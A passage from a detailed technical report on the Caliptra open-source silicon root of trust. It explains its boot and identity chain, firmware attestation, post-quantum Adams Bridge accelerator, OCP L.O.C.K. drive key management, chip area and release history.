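SemiAnalysis also concluded that Google and Microsoft would "eventually" require Caliptra in all the processors, networking chips, and memory and storage controllers they bought for their data centres. The newsletter inferred this from its conversations and gave no starting date. Neither company had announced such a policy.

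If the two companies imposed the requirement, it would probably do more for adoption than the licence or the trademark. A company that makes drive controllers may see little benefit in redesigning them around someone else's root of trust, but it can hardly afford to lose Google and Microsoft as customers. The requirement would not directly affect chips for other clouds. Amazon, for example, designed its own hardware and was not a member of the Open Compute Project at the time, according to Shah.

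The 2024 target is ambiguous because "in their own silicon" could mean a tape-out, working samples or chips in use, but it was ambitious on any of these readings. The end of 2024 was only 26 months after the draft specification, whereas OpenTitan took 43 months to get from its public launch to tape-out. Caliptra did have a smaller design, blocks that OpenTitan had already tested and the backing of four large companies. Its presenters were still optimistic at Hot Chips in August 2023, where they said that "multiple partners" were planning products but did not name the partners or the chips.

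## Caliptra 1.x, 2023 to 2024: how the block boots, identifies and attests a chip

Caliptra Core, the block in Caliptra 1.x, is a small computer inside a larger chip, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. The rest of the chip (the host SoC) can reach it only through a narrow interface.

### The hardware

The processor is VeeR EL2, a 32-bit RISC-V core, with 48 KB of ROM, 128 KB of instruction memory and 128 KB of data memory. According to the Open Compute Project, the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process. At 400 MHz it boots and generates its keys and certificates in less than 200 milliseconds, then sits idle until the host sends a command.

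Caliptra protects its secrets largely with a **key vault**, a set of 32 slots that the processor cannot read. To use a key, the firmware gives a cryptographic engine the number of a slot, and the engine fetches the key over its own wiring. When the engine derives a new key from an old one, it writes the result straight into another slot. Settings on each slot limit which engines may use its key. A bug in the firmware might therefore let an attacker sign false reports while in control of the chip, but it should not let them copy the key and use it elsewhere.

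Caliptra has engines for hashing, HMAC (a hash that also takes a secret key) and elliptic-curve signatures. A published design helps an attacker trying to recover keys from the chip's power use, so the engineers mix random values into the calculations. According to the Caliptra specification and its companion hardware document, this makes the HMAC engine about 10% slower and the main step of an elliptic-curve signature about 50% slower.

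The engineers measured 200,000 key generations and 20,000 signatures, and the results showed no dependence on the secret inputs. In another test, they varied the message over 64,000 signatures and found one large signal and a few small ones just above their threshold. The large signal came from the message itself, so it revealed nothing secret. A chipmaker can't assume the same results for its own silicon, because the layout and power supply will be different.

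Caliptra also has 32 **measurement registers** of 384 bits each, called PCRs. Software extends them the same way it extends a TPM's registers. Caliptra uses the first four for its own firmware and the last for measurements from the host's early boot, which leaves 27 for other uses.

The host sends commands through the **mailbox**, a shared 128 KB buffer. A host component first reads a lock register, which claims the mailbox if it is free. The component then writes a command code, the data length and the data, and sets an "execute" bit. Caliptra's processor wakes, carries out the command and leaves a response. The hardware identifies the sender of each request and ignores writes from any component that does not hold the lock.

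### From reset to two identities

When the chip powers on, the host releases Caliptra from reset and copies the contents of Caliptra's fuses into registers. Caliptra also reads a signal that shows whether the chip is in debug mode. If it is, the hardware replaces the secrets with publicly known values, so a chip with an open debug port can't produce its normal identity. Otherwise, the registers lock once the host reports that it has finished, and Caliptra's processor starts running its ROM.

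One of the registers now holds the **unique device secret** (UDS), a 384-bit value that differs on every chip. The fuses store it in scrambled form. A decryption circuit unscrambles it with a key built into Caliptra's hardware and puts the result in the key vault. The ROM then wipes the scrambled value and the key from their registers.

The scrambling key can be the same for every chip of one model, or it can come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output is unique to each chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The specification prefers a unique key. It treats any secret shared by all chips as worthless within a number of quarters, because an attacker can extract it by destroying a single chip.

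Scrambling would have made it harder for Shen and Qin to extract the fused secret from AMD's Milan processors. Their method would recover only the scrambled value from a Caliptra chip, and the attacker would still need the scrambling key. The host's fuse controller, which is not part of Caliptra 1.x, determines whether software can blow those fuses.

The ROM uses the UDS to derive the chip's first identity, which the specification calls IDevID (initial device identity). The project's ROM specification gives the formulas, in which KDF is a key derivation function built on HMAC. It turns a secret and a text label into a new secret, and nobody can recover the input from the output. The keygen function turns a secret into a private key and its matching public key.

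manufacturer secret = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

manufacturer key pair = keygen(KDF(manufacturer secret, "idevid_keygen"))

The ROM erases the UDS as soon as it has the manufacturer secret. The same UDS always produces the same key pair, so the manufacturer needs to certify the public key only once, in the factory. Caliptra outputs a certificate request, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs a certificate with no practical expiry date. An attacker on the factory network could replace the request with one for a key of their own. Version 1.0 does not prevent this, and the specification leaves the manufacturer to secure the connection. (Version 2.0 added an authentication code to the request.)

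The second identity, LDevID (local device identity), also depends on a value from the chip's owner:

owner secret = HMAC(HMAC(manufacturer secret, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)

owner key pair = keygen(KDF(owner secret, "ldevid_keygen"))

The **field entropy** is a random value that the owner can burn into the chip's fuses after delivery. It protects against someone who copied the UDS earlier, perhaps in the factory. That person can compute the manufacturer key and impersonate the chip indefinitely, because nobody can renew that identity. But they can't compute the owner key once the owner adds field entropy. The owner records the new public key when installing the chip and accepts only that key afterwards.

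This protection has limits. The thief could use the stolen manufacturer key to certify a false owner key during installation, so the owner needs another way to confirm that the key came from the right chip. The chip has room for only two field entropy values of 16 bytes each, and a second-hand buyer may find both already used. Field entropy also doesn't help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when the chip goes back to the manufacturer for repair. Field entropy is optional, and without it the owner key is no weaker than the manufacturer key.

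The ROM uses the manufacturer's private key for this chip to sign a certificate for the owner key, then erases that private key. No software on the chip can use the manufacturer identity until the next full restart.

### Checking the firmware and deriving its keys

Caliptra 1.x can't read the flash chip, so the host's ROM copies Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox. The firmware package contains the **first mutable code** (FMC), a small program that runs straight after Caliptra's own ROM, and the **runtime firmware**, which handles commands from then on.

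Caliptra's ROM hashes the manufacturer's public keys in the package and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. If the owner has fused a hash of its own keys, the ROM checks those too and requires both signatures. It rejects any manufacturer key that the fuses mark as revoked.

The signatures cover only a short header, which contains the hash of a table of contents. The table contains the hash and security version number of each program, so a valid signature on the header protects the whole package. The ROM recomputes each hash and compares the version numbers with the minimums in the fuses.

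A fuse setting can make the ROM require a second type of signature, LMS, alongside the elliptic-curve one. LMS relies on hash functions, like the scheme in OpenTitan's ROM, and should resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 1,620 bytes, about a fifth the size of the smallest in OpenTitan's original scheme, but each key can sign only 2¹⁵ (32,768) times. The attestation keys in 1.x use only elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge attestation reports even if they couldn't forge the firmware's signatures.

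Once the firmware has passed, the ROM clears the register PCR0 and extends it four times. It adds the chip's settings, including whether debug is open and whether rollback protection is on, then the hash of the manufacturer's keys, the hash of the owner's keys and the hash of the FMC. The register's final value goes into the next key:

FMC secret = KDF(owner secret, "fmc_alias_cdi", PCR0)

FMC key pair = keygen(KDF(FMC secret, "fmc_alias_keygen"))

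The ROM signs a certificate for the FMC's public key with the owner's private key, erases that private key and starts the FMC. The FMC similarly mixes its own secret with a hash of the runtime firmware, derives a new key pair from the result and signs a certificate for the new public key. Before the runtime firmware starts, the FMC cuts off access to its own secret and private key, so a flaw in the runtime firmware does not expose the keys of the earlier stages.

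The result is a chain of certificates that a verifier can follow from the manufacturer down to the code now running:

| Certificate | Signed with | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Manufacturer's certificate authority | The chip is genuine |
| LDevID | IDevID key | The owner key belongs to that chip |
| FMC alias | LDevID key | Hash and version of the FMC, debug state, and the manufacturer's and owner's signing keys |
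| Runtime alias | FMC alias key | Hash and version of the runtime firmware |
| DPE leaf | Runtime alias key | Measurements of the host's components |

An owner can also issue its own certificate for the IDevID, LDevID or FMC key. A cloud company that does this can check its machines without contacting the manufacturer.

### What happens when one byte changes

If an attacker changes one byte of the FMC in the flash chip beside an AI accelerator, the signature on the header is still valid because the header hasn't changed. But the hash of the FMC no longer matches the table of contents, so the ROM refuses to run it. If the attacker also corrected the table, its hash would no longer match the one in the header, and correcting the header would invalidate the signature.

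The host may still need to start the accelerator to report the fault. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* describes a command for this that replaces Caliptra's current secret with zeros. The accelerator can then boot, but a verifier will reject its reports because their signing key has no valid certificate. Attestation works again only after a full restart.

If the attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key and signs the altered firmware with it, the ROM accepts the package. (If the owner has fused its own keys, the attacker also needs the owner's signing key.) The one-byte change flips about half of the 384 bits in the FMC's hash. The new hash changes the value of PCR0, which changes the FMC secret and the FMC key pair. The runtime keys change too, because they depend on the FMC secret.

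The ROM then certifies the new key and writes the new hash into the certificate. The certificate is genuine and chains back to the manufacturer, so a verifier that checked only signatures would approve the accelerator. The verifier must also compare the FMC's hash with a list of approved values. It finds no match and rejects the accelerator, so a company that was about to send its model's decryption key withholds it.

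The altered firmware can't pass the check with the old certificate, because it would need the old private key to sign the verifier's nonce. It can't derive that key because the ROM overwrote the owner secret before the FMC started. It also can't issue itself a certificate with the old hash, because the ROM has erased the owner's private key.

If the changed byte is in the runtime firmware instead, the FMC's key stays the same and the new hash appears in the runtime certificate. If it is in the accelerator's own firmware, none of these keys change, so the verifier depends on a measurement from the host.

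### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies want to fix security bugs without restarting servers, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the host keeps running. It can't replace the FMC this way because a new FMC would need a new certificate, and the designers judged it unsafe to keep the owner's private key available to sign one.

These updates complicate attestation. One accelerator might move from version A to version C directly, while another passes through version B, which turns out to have a serious flaw. Both now run C, but an attacker may have used the flaw in B to tamper with data that C inherited. Caliptra therefore keeps one register with the current measurement of the runtime firmware and another that accumulates every measurement since the last full restart. If a, b and c are the measurements of the three versions, the cumulative register ends up with a different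 value for each history:

A to C: H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ c)

A to B to C: H(H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c)

The verifier also receives a log of the updates and recomputes the register's value from it. The log doesn't need protection, because a log without B won't reproduce the register's value. Malicious code in B could alter the host's measurements, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, but it couldn't remove the evidence that B had run.

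### How the host adds its own firmware

So far the report covers only Caliptra's firmware, but a customer cares at least as much about the accelerator's. Before the host's ROM runs the next piece of firmware, it hashes that firmware and sends Caliptra the 48-byte hash, a short label and a version number, using the STASH_MEASUREMENT command. Each later stage of the host's firmware does the same for the next stage. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight of these measurements before its own firmware loads. A ninth causes a fatal error, and the chip must not attest again until a full restart.

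Caliptra cannot check that a hash from the host is correct. The specification's threat table leaves the countermeasure blank for false measurements from the host and for measurements that an attacker changes on their way to Caliptra, though it lists one for most other threats.

The host can ask for a signed report in two ways. In the simpler one, it sends a nonce, and Caliptra returns the values of all 32 registers with a signature over a hash of those values and the nonce. Dedicated circuits read the registers and compute the hash, which makes it hard for compromised runtime firmware to substitute false values.

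The more flexible way is the **DICE Protection Environment** (DPE), a service that lets other components use identities without holding any keys. An accelerator, for example, has to identify itself to the rest of the server through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The accelerator's SPDM software passes the verifier's challenge to Caliptra, which signs it.

The DPE keeps a record, called a context, for each component that uses it. A context holds the component's measurements and a link to the context it came from, so the contexts form a tree whose root is the measurement of Caliptra's runtime firmware. When a component asks for a signature, Caliptra collects the measurements on the path from that component to the root and derives a key from them:

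leaf secret = KDF(runtime secret, label, measurements on the path)

Caliptra turns the leaf secret into a key pair, signs the data, then erases both the secret and the private key. It can derive the same key for the next request as long as the measurements have not changed. The key's certificate lists the measurements on the path, so the verifier can compare each one with an approved value.

A malicious component could try to fill Caliptra's memory with contexts and block other components. To prevent this, version 1.0 limits a single privileged component, which the signed firmware package identifies, to eight active contexts, and all the others to 16 in total. Only the privileged component can obtain a finished certificate from the DPE. The others receive a certificate request that another party has to sign.

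The host can also protect stored data by giving a secret to a TPM, which releases it only if the host can show that it has access to a particular DPE key. A CPU that went from microcode A to B to C while running has a different key from one that started with C, so the host would lose access to the secret after the next restart. To prevent this, the DPE can calculate which key the host will have after a restart, and the host can reseal the secret to that key before it shuts down.

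### Which ROM is in charge

In Caliptra 1.x the host's own ROM controls the boot, an arrangement the project calls **passive mode**. The host's root of trust and Caliptra start at the same time, according to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), and the host then sends its measurements to Caliptra. Caliptra can verify a signature on the host's firmware, but the host controls whether that check runs and what happens after it. A chip in passive mode can therefore have sound attestation but poor secure boot, or the reverse.

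Version 2.0 introduced **subsystem mode**, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole SoC and provides secure boot as well as attestation, according to the 2.1 specification. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* also calls this active mode and states that passive mode works as it did in 1.x.

The main security difference is how far a customer has to trust the host's ROM. In passive mode, an attacker who used a bug like the one in Nvidia's Tegra X1 to take over the host's ROM could run malicious firmware and send Caliptra the hashes of the genuine version. Caliptra would sign those hashes, and every certificate in the chain would be valid.

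The 1.0 documents mention modes called "Boot Media Integrated" and "Boot Media Dependent", and the RTL includes a controller for reading flash, although the project did not support using it in the first generation. These are probably left over from the more ambitious 2022 plan, in which Caliptra would start first in new chips.

### The threat model

The specification assumes that a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the outside of the chip package. The attacker may disturb the voltage or clock, aim electromagnetic pulses at the chip, measure its power use and emissions, or listen to its sounds. The attacker may also expose the chip to extreme temperatures, for example by pouring liquid nitrogen over the package. Attacks that require removing the package lid are out of scope.

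Remote attackers may send any command through the mailbox, exploit bugs in the design or the firmware, and time Caliptra's operations. For the most valuable secrets, such as the UDS, the specification assumes the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the SoC, including Caliptra's firmware. This is why the key vault is in hardware and the ROM erases each secret so early.

Although opening the package is out of scope, the specification still calls for chipmakers to shield the fuses so well that nobody can read them without destroying the chip. Otherwise, a supply-chain attacker with plenty of time could extract the UDS, send the working chip on to a data centre and impersonate it later without anyone noticing. If extraction destroys the chip, the attacker has to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain in its place, which is much harder.

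The specification treats power measurements as less of a concern, on the grounds that Caliptra occupies less than one square millimetre of a large SoC and only an extremely resourceful attacker could pick out its signal among all the others. This argument is reasonable when the processor is busy, but less convincing at the start of a boot, when Caliptra derives its most important keys and much of the chip may still be idle.

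The integrator is responsible for much of the remaining security. It supplies the physical source of randomness, the fuses and the fuse controller, and must prevent changeable code from reading the secrets in the fuses. It can connect its own random number generator in place of Caliptra's, but the specification discourages this in production chips because it gives weaker assurance. The integrator's circuits also signal to Caliptra whether the SoC is in debug mode. If they fail to report that a debug port is open, Caliptra will keep using its normal secrets.

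A verifier can see only some of the integrator's choices. For example, manufacturers that prefer to handle rollback with a separate chip can switch off Caliptra's rollback protection with a fuse. Caliptra records that setting in PCR0 and in a hash in the FMC certificate, so a customer can detect it. But no certificate shows how well the manufacturer shielded the fuses or whether the chip resists voltage glitches.

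### Versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2

The specification, the RTL, the ROM and the firmware each have their own version number. The final 1.0 specification appeared in March 2024, 17 months after the draft. The code may have a different release date, since the Hot Chips presenters had scheduled the RTL and ROM for August 2023. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, the project's official list of versions, gives no dates for the 1.0 code or for either of the later versions.

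| Version | RTL | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | First complete design |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | Faster elliptic-curve and LMS circuits, a command to verify LMS signatures, and 16 contexts for the privileged component instead of eight |
| 1.2 | No new RTL; uses 1.1 | Approval of host firmware against a signed list, more ways to request certificates, and larger DPE certificates |

The most important addition in 1.2 is a signed list of approved firmware hashes, which the host gives Caliptra in a manifest. Before running a program, the host sends Caliptra the program's hash, and Caliptra records it and reports whether it is on the list. Caliptra 1.0 could only store such a hash, so this is a step towards secure boot for the whole chip. Caliptra still relies on the host to send the right hash and to obey the answer.

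Neither 1.1 nor 1.2 changed the overall design, and the documentation for 1.2 still includes revision 1.0 of the main specification. The 1.2 runtime firmware also works on older hardware, so a chip with 1.0 RTL can gain the signed list through an update. It can't gain the faster circuits. It also has to keep its 1.0 ROM permanently, so it can't gain the new command for retrieving the manufacturer's certificate request after boot, which needs the 1.2 ROM. A product described as supporting "Caliptra 1.2" could therefore contain any of three combinations of RTL and ROM.

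## Caliptra 2.x, 2024 to 2026: a full security subsystem with post-quantum cryptography

Caliptra 1.x gave a chip an identity and signed its measurements, but integrators had to build most of the security functions around it, including a fuse controller, a way to track whether a chip was still in the factory, a processor to manage the boot, and a means of recovering from corrupt firmware. Companies usually keep such parts private, so outsiders had little chance of finding mistakes in them. In October 2024, the project announced in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* that version 2.0 would supply these parts in a larger package, the Caliptra Subsystem, and called post-quantum cryptography the "single most important priority" for the release.

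### What the Subsystem adds

The **Manufacturer Control Unit** (MCU), a second RISC-V processor, runs the chipmaker's own firmware. It releases the chip's other blocks from reset, sets their security permissions, configures pins and sets up glitch detectors. Caliptra checks the signature on the MCU's firmware, measures the firmware and loads it. The MCU then uses Caliptra to check, measure and load the firmware for the rest of the chip.

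The MCU has no cryptographic circuits. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires the MCU to use Caliptra for every security check and for attestation protocols such as SPDM. Hardware labels each of the MCU's bus requests with its identity, so the MCU's firmware cannot pass off a request as Caliptra's. Only Caliptra can read or write the memory for the MCU's firmware until Caliptra has finished its checks.

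This arrangement makes the founders' ban on private versions easier to follow, because chipmakers can put their own code on the MCU and leave Caliptra's ROM and firmware unchanged. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides describe a development kit for the MCU with emulators, a reference ROM written in Rust, and the Tock operating system, which isolates applications from its core. Chipmakers can adapt this code, so some private code remains in the boot path, including the MCU's own ROM.

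The **fuse controller** separates secrets from ordinary settings. Dedicated circuits copy the unique device secret from the fuses to Caliptra, and in a production chip no ROM or firmware on any processor can read it. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors relied on fuses that software could still write to. Publishing the controller's design doesn't rule out a similar flaw, but outsiders can now look for one before a chip is manufactured.

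The **life-cycle controller** records what stage a chip has reached, such as manufacturing or production. It handles transitions between stages entirely in hardware, with redundant logic to resist glitches. To debug a production chip, an engineer needs authorisation through Caliptra, which uses post-quantum algorithms for the check.

Integrators still have to supply the fuse memory, the physical source of randomness and the bus that connects these blocks to the rest of the chip. The project tested the Subsystem with a simulated bus and assumed that everything on it ran from the same clock. A chip with several clocks would need further testing.

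### Firmware over a bus

In passive mode, the host's ROM supplies Caliptra's firmware. **Streaming boot** lets another device send it at start-up instead. That device is typically the BMC, which sends it over I3C, a bus that connects chips on a circuit board.

The BMC sends the firmware in pieces of up to 256 bytes. After each piece, the I3C block raises a signal, and a circuit in Caliptra collects the data. After sending the whole image, the BMC writes to a control register to activate the image. Caliptra authenticates the image and clears the register, and the BMC can then send the next one. Caliptra receives its own firmware this way, then a signed manifest for the chip's other firmware, then the MCU's firmware. The MCU can't interfere with the data registers until the process is complete.

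Streaming boot also provides the recovery function that Caliptra 1.x lacked. If a remote attacker corrupts an accelerator's stored firmware, the BMC can send a good copy. An attacker who controls the BMC can stop the accelerator from starting, but can't make Caliptra accept firmware without a valid signature.

Some chips keep their firmware in their own flash or receive it over a different connection. On these chips, the MCU can send the data to the I3C block over the internal AXI bus. Caliptra's ROM reads the same registers in both cases, so it doesn't need separate code for each kind of storage.

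### How Adams Bridge works

Caliptra 1.x signed attestation reports only with elliptic curves, so version 2.0 added Adams Bridge, an accelerator for lattice cryptography. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The first version of Adams Bridge handled only ML-DSA, a signature algorithm. The second, in Caliptra 2.1, also handles ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key.

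Both algorithms create a public key from a public matrix A and two secrets with small entries, s and e:

t = A·s + e

Anyone could solve the equation for s if it did not include e, which researchers believe makes it too hard even for a quantum computer. The entries are polynomials with 256 coefficients, so much of the work is multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a pair directly takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 small multiplications. Adams Bridge uses the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform. It transforms both polynomials, multiplies their matching coefficients and transforms the result back, which takes far fewer steps.

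ML-DSA and ML-KEM can share the same transform circuits, although their NTTs have different numbers of layers. Each layer combines the coefficients in pairs. Adams Bridge has four units for this, arranged so that each pass over the data completes two layers. ML-DSA has eight layers and needs four passes. ML-KEM has seven, so on the last pass the second pair of units lets the data through unchanged, as CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* explains. ML-KEM also requires odd and even coefficients to be kept apart, so the circuit swaps some inputs before the last layer and restores their order afterwards.

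Adding the second algorithm did not make the accelerator larger, partly because of this sharing and partly because the designers had found a more compact way to do the protected arithmetic. The combined accelerator occupies 0.1096 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*. Saarinen (2025) quotes 0.114 square millimetres for the first version in a conference talk, *Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks*.

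At 600 MHz, ML-DSA takes 26 microseconds to generate a key pair, 61 to sign and 31 to verify. ML-KEM takes 11 microseconds to generate a key pair, 14 to create a shared secret and 20 to recover it. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues calculate that their design is 27% more efficient for ML-DSA than the best earlier designs, measured by area multiplied by time.

The published signing time covers a single attempt. ML-DSA discards any candidate signature that could reveal something about the secret key, and only about 26% of candidates pass. Saarinen gives an average of 139,150 clock cycles per signature, or about 230 microseconds at 600 MHz, nearly four times the published time. According to the designers' slides (Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*), that is still about five times as fast as Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine.

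Post-quantum keys are also much larger. An ML-DSA secret key at this strength takes up nearly 5,000 bytes, compared with 48 for Caliptra's elliptic-curve keys. To save space, the key vault holds only a short seed, and Adams Bridge regenerates the full key each time it signs.

### Protection against power measurements

Adams Bridge uses two methods to hide secrets from someone measuring the chip's power use. **Masking** splits a secret number into two random shares and computes on them separately, so neither share alone reveals the number. **Shuffling** performs the steps in a random order, which makes it harder to match a measurement to a particular coefficient.

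The designers masked only the multiplication of coefficients and the first layer of the inverse transform, and left key generation unmasked. After that first layer, the circuit recombines the shares and relies on shuffling, with 64 possible orders per layer, according to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026).

Masking's effect on chip area and speed probably explains much of this compromise. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report that even partial masking has a sixfold area overhead and slows signing by 37% and ML-KEM by about 10%. Their tests with a million power measurements found no leak in the masked parts, but outside researchers dispute whether the protection is sufficient.

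The Adams Bridge circuit follows a fixed sequence of operations, so a chipmaker can't change it with an update after manufacture. Firmware can add checks before or after an operation, but a weakness in the masking would last as long as the chip.

### OCP L.O.C.K. and the problem of old drives

Cloud companies need to be sure that no customer data leaves a data centre on a discarded drive. Many drives encrypt everything they store, so deleting the encryption key should make the data unreadable. But cloud companies don't generally trust drives to delete the key properly, and their default policy is to destroy the hardware, according to CHIPS Alliance's L.O.C.K. specification (2025).

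L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) has Caliptra manage those keys. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and they introduced it in August 2024 at the storage conference Future Memory Storage. It requires version 2.1 or later of the Subsystem.

In a drive with L.O.C.K., the drive's firmware runs on the MCU. When a server unlocks some data, this firmware sends a command to Caliptra, which recovers the encryption key and writes it directly into the drive's encryption engine, so the firmware never has access to the key. This should protect the data even if a thief has the manufacturer's signing key and can run any firmware on the stolen drive.

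Caliptra needs several other keys to recover each encryption key:

epoch key = KDF(soft key, hard key)

protecting secret = KDF(epoch key, data owner's key, any other parties' keys)

The drive stores the soft key in flash and derives the hard key from a random seed in its fuses. Reading any data on the drive requires both keys, so destroying either one makes everything unreadable. The drive can replace the soft key as often as necessary, but an expert might recover an old copy from the flash. Wiping the seed in the fuses gives much stronger assurance that the data is unrecoverable, but uses up one of the drive's 4 to 16 seed slots. Owners will probably save this for occasions such as selling the drive.

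Caliptra can then sign a report on the state of these keys, so the owner can check that the erasure worked before the drive leaves the building, instead of relying on the drive's firmware. *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) calls this attested cryptographic erasure.

The other parties' keys let someone besides the data's owner control access. For example, a drive can stay locked until a remote server supplies an access key, encrypted for the drive so that the computer containing it can't read the key. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), an industry standard published in April, grew out of L.O.C.K.

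L.O.C.K. still requires some trust in the drive maker, which supplies the encryption engine and the firmware that matches keys to areas of the drive. A bug could leave data encrypted under the wrong key even if no key leaks. Products with L.O.C.K. are therefore expected to go through OCP S.A.F.E., a scheme in which approved outsiders audit hardware and firmware.

L.O.C.K. gives drive makers a better reason to adopt Caliptra than attestation alone, because their largest customers could reuse or sell drives they now destroy. The specification calls L.O.C.K. a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's storage products, meaning the companies plan to include it in a future generation, but names no products or dates.

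### How much of a chip it takes up

Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, gave a gate count for every block in the Subsystem:

| Part | Gates | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Adams Bridge | 521,368 | 32% |
| Elliptic-curve engine | 270,156 | 16% |
| Caliptra's processor | 117,796 | 7% |
| Other blocks in Caliptra Core | 449,131 | 27% |
| MCU processor | 131,826 | 8% |
| Fuse and life-cycle controllers, I3C and other Subsystem blocks | 147,617 | 9% |
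| Published total | 1,640,145 | 100% |

The parts that turn Caliptra Core into a complete subsystem account for only 17% of the gates. Adams Bridge alone is almost twice as large as those parts combined. The individual blocks add up to about 2,000 fewer gates than the published total.

The design also has 521 KB of memory for firmware and 64 KB for Adams Bridge. A rough transistor count assumes four transistors per gate, as in a simple two-input gate, and six per bit of memory:

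logic: 1,640,145 × 4 ≈ 6.6 million

memory: 585 × 1,024 × 8 × 6 ≈ 28.8 million

The Subsystem has about 35 million transistors in total. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion, so one copy of the Subsystem would account for about 0.017% of them.

This could be an underestimate, because "gate" has no single definition. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* puts Adams Bridge at about 1.17 million gate equivalents, and Saarinen used the first version's area to estimate 3 million. Kelly's figure may count the standard building blocks in the layout, many of which contain more than four transistors. The 521 KB also seems to exclude the MCU's memory, whose size each chipmaker chooses.

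Scaling all the logic up to match Saarinen's estimate and adding 512 KB of memory for the MCU gives about 92 million transistors, or 0.044% of a Blackwell GPU. Putting a copy in each of Blackwell's two large dies would still take less than 0.1%. Space is therefore unlikely to explain any delay in AI accelerators. It could matter more in drive controllers and BMCs, which are much smaller chips.

### Planned and actual release dates

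| Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 RTL design freeze | October 2024 | No date published |
| 2.0 RTL freeze after verification | February 2025 | Release in April 2025 |
| 2.0 specification | Together with the firmware | July 2025 |
| 2.1 release | September 2025 | RTL announced in October 2025 |
| 2.2 release | No date published | No confirmed release by early December 2026 |

Version 2.0 was about two months late, and 2.1 about one. Those are small delays for a hardware project, especially one that needs four large companies to agree. But an integrator in April 2025 didn't yet have everything it needed for a finished chip. The Subsystem documents reached only the release-candidate stage on 30 April. In late May, Saarinen noted that the project was still writing the firmware that uses Adams Bridge. The main Caliptra specification for 2.0 followed in July.

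The hardware needed corrections too. In its list of releases, CHIPS Alliance now advises integrators to use only version 2.0.2 or later of the 2.0 RTL because of "ROM compatibility requirements". A company that taped out with an earlier version could have ended up with chips that can't run the supported ROM. After CHIPS Alliance announces a release, a cautious company would therefore still wait for the ROM and the first few corrections before taping out.

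CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the version 2.1 RTL on 15 October 2025, with ML-KEM, L.O.C.K. and support for transferring ownership of a chip. A day earlier, Microsoft described the checks behind each release in Kelly's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025). Teams from the founding companies validate the design, and outside firms use formal verification to prove mathematically that its circuits have certain properties. The project publishes the test results with the code.

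### Version 2.2 and booting over USB

Version 2.2 will let a chip receive its firmware over USB 2.0 as well as I3C. CHIPS Alliance (2026) described the feature in August, in its list of talks for the Open Compute Project's October summit. Caliptra handles the USB connection in hardware during boot. It can then hand control to another processor in the chip, which can use the same connection for routine management.

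USB 2.0 is much faster than I3C, with a nominal speed of 480 megabits per second against 12.5 for I3C in its basic mode. At those speeds, a 16 MB firmware image would take at least ten seconds over I3C and just over a quarter of a second over USB. There is also a wider effort to simplify AI servers, which use several incompatible management connections. The summit programme included a panel on USB as a common interface, with speakers from Nvidia, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle.

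There is no clear public evidence of a finished 2.2 release by early December 2026. In May 2026, 2.1 was still the newest version on the official list. The August description presents the USB hardware as an existing feature but calls the method for developing its firmware "anticipated". Another talk covered new tests for 2.2 by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft, so the hardware was evidently well advanced by then. If 2.2 is still unfinished, 14 months have already passed since 2.1.

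### Whether to skip 1.x and wait

CHIPS Alliance's slides date version 1.0 to February 2024 and 1.1 to September 2024. Counting 2.0 and 2.1, the project released four versions in 20 months. The Caliptra hardware in a chip can't be changed once the chip is made, so a company choosing a version has to consider what customers will need several years later.

Post-quantum cryptography is the strongest reason to skip 1.x. A US policy quoted by Saarinen requires new products for national security systems to use algorithms from CNSA 2.0, a government-approved list, from 1 January 2027 unless they have an exemption or waiver. ML-DSA-87 is the only version of ML-DSA on that list and the only one Adams Bridge supports. US civilian agencies have until 2035 to migrate. The 2027 rule directly affects only part of the market, but a chipmaker is unlikely to design a separate processor for government customers.

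A company choosing a root of trust in late 2024 could have used version 1.1 immediately. Its chip might well have gone on sale in 2026 or 2027 with elliptic-curve attestation, and no firmware update could have added the Adams Bridge hardware to replace it. The company could have had ML-DSA by waiting about six months. It would also have avoided doing some of the integration twice, because version 2.0 replaced the bus interface that connects Caliptra to the host, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*.

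Chipmakers also had reasons to use 1.x rather than wait for 2.x. Missing a tape-out can delay a whole product, and few companies would accept that to get a newer root of trust. A chip with Caliptra 1.x can check firmware with LMS signatures, which CNSA 2.0 permits, and the chipmaker could add post-quantum attestation in a separate block of its own. Some companies didn't wait, since CHIPS Alliance named AMD and the server-chip companies ASPEED and Axiado as integrators of 1.x in October 2024.

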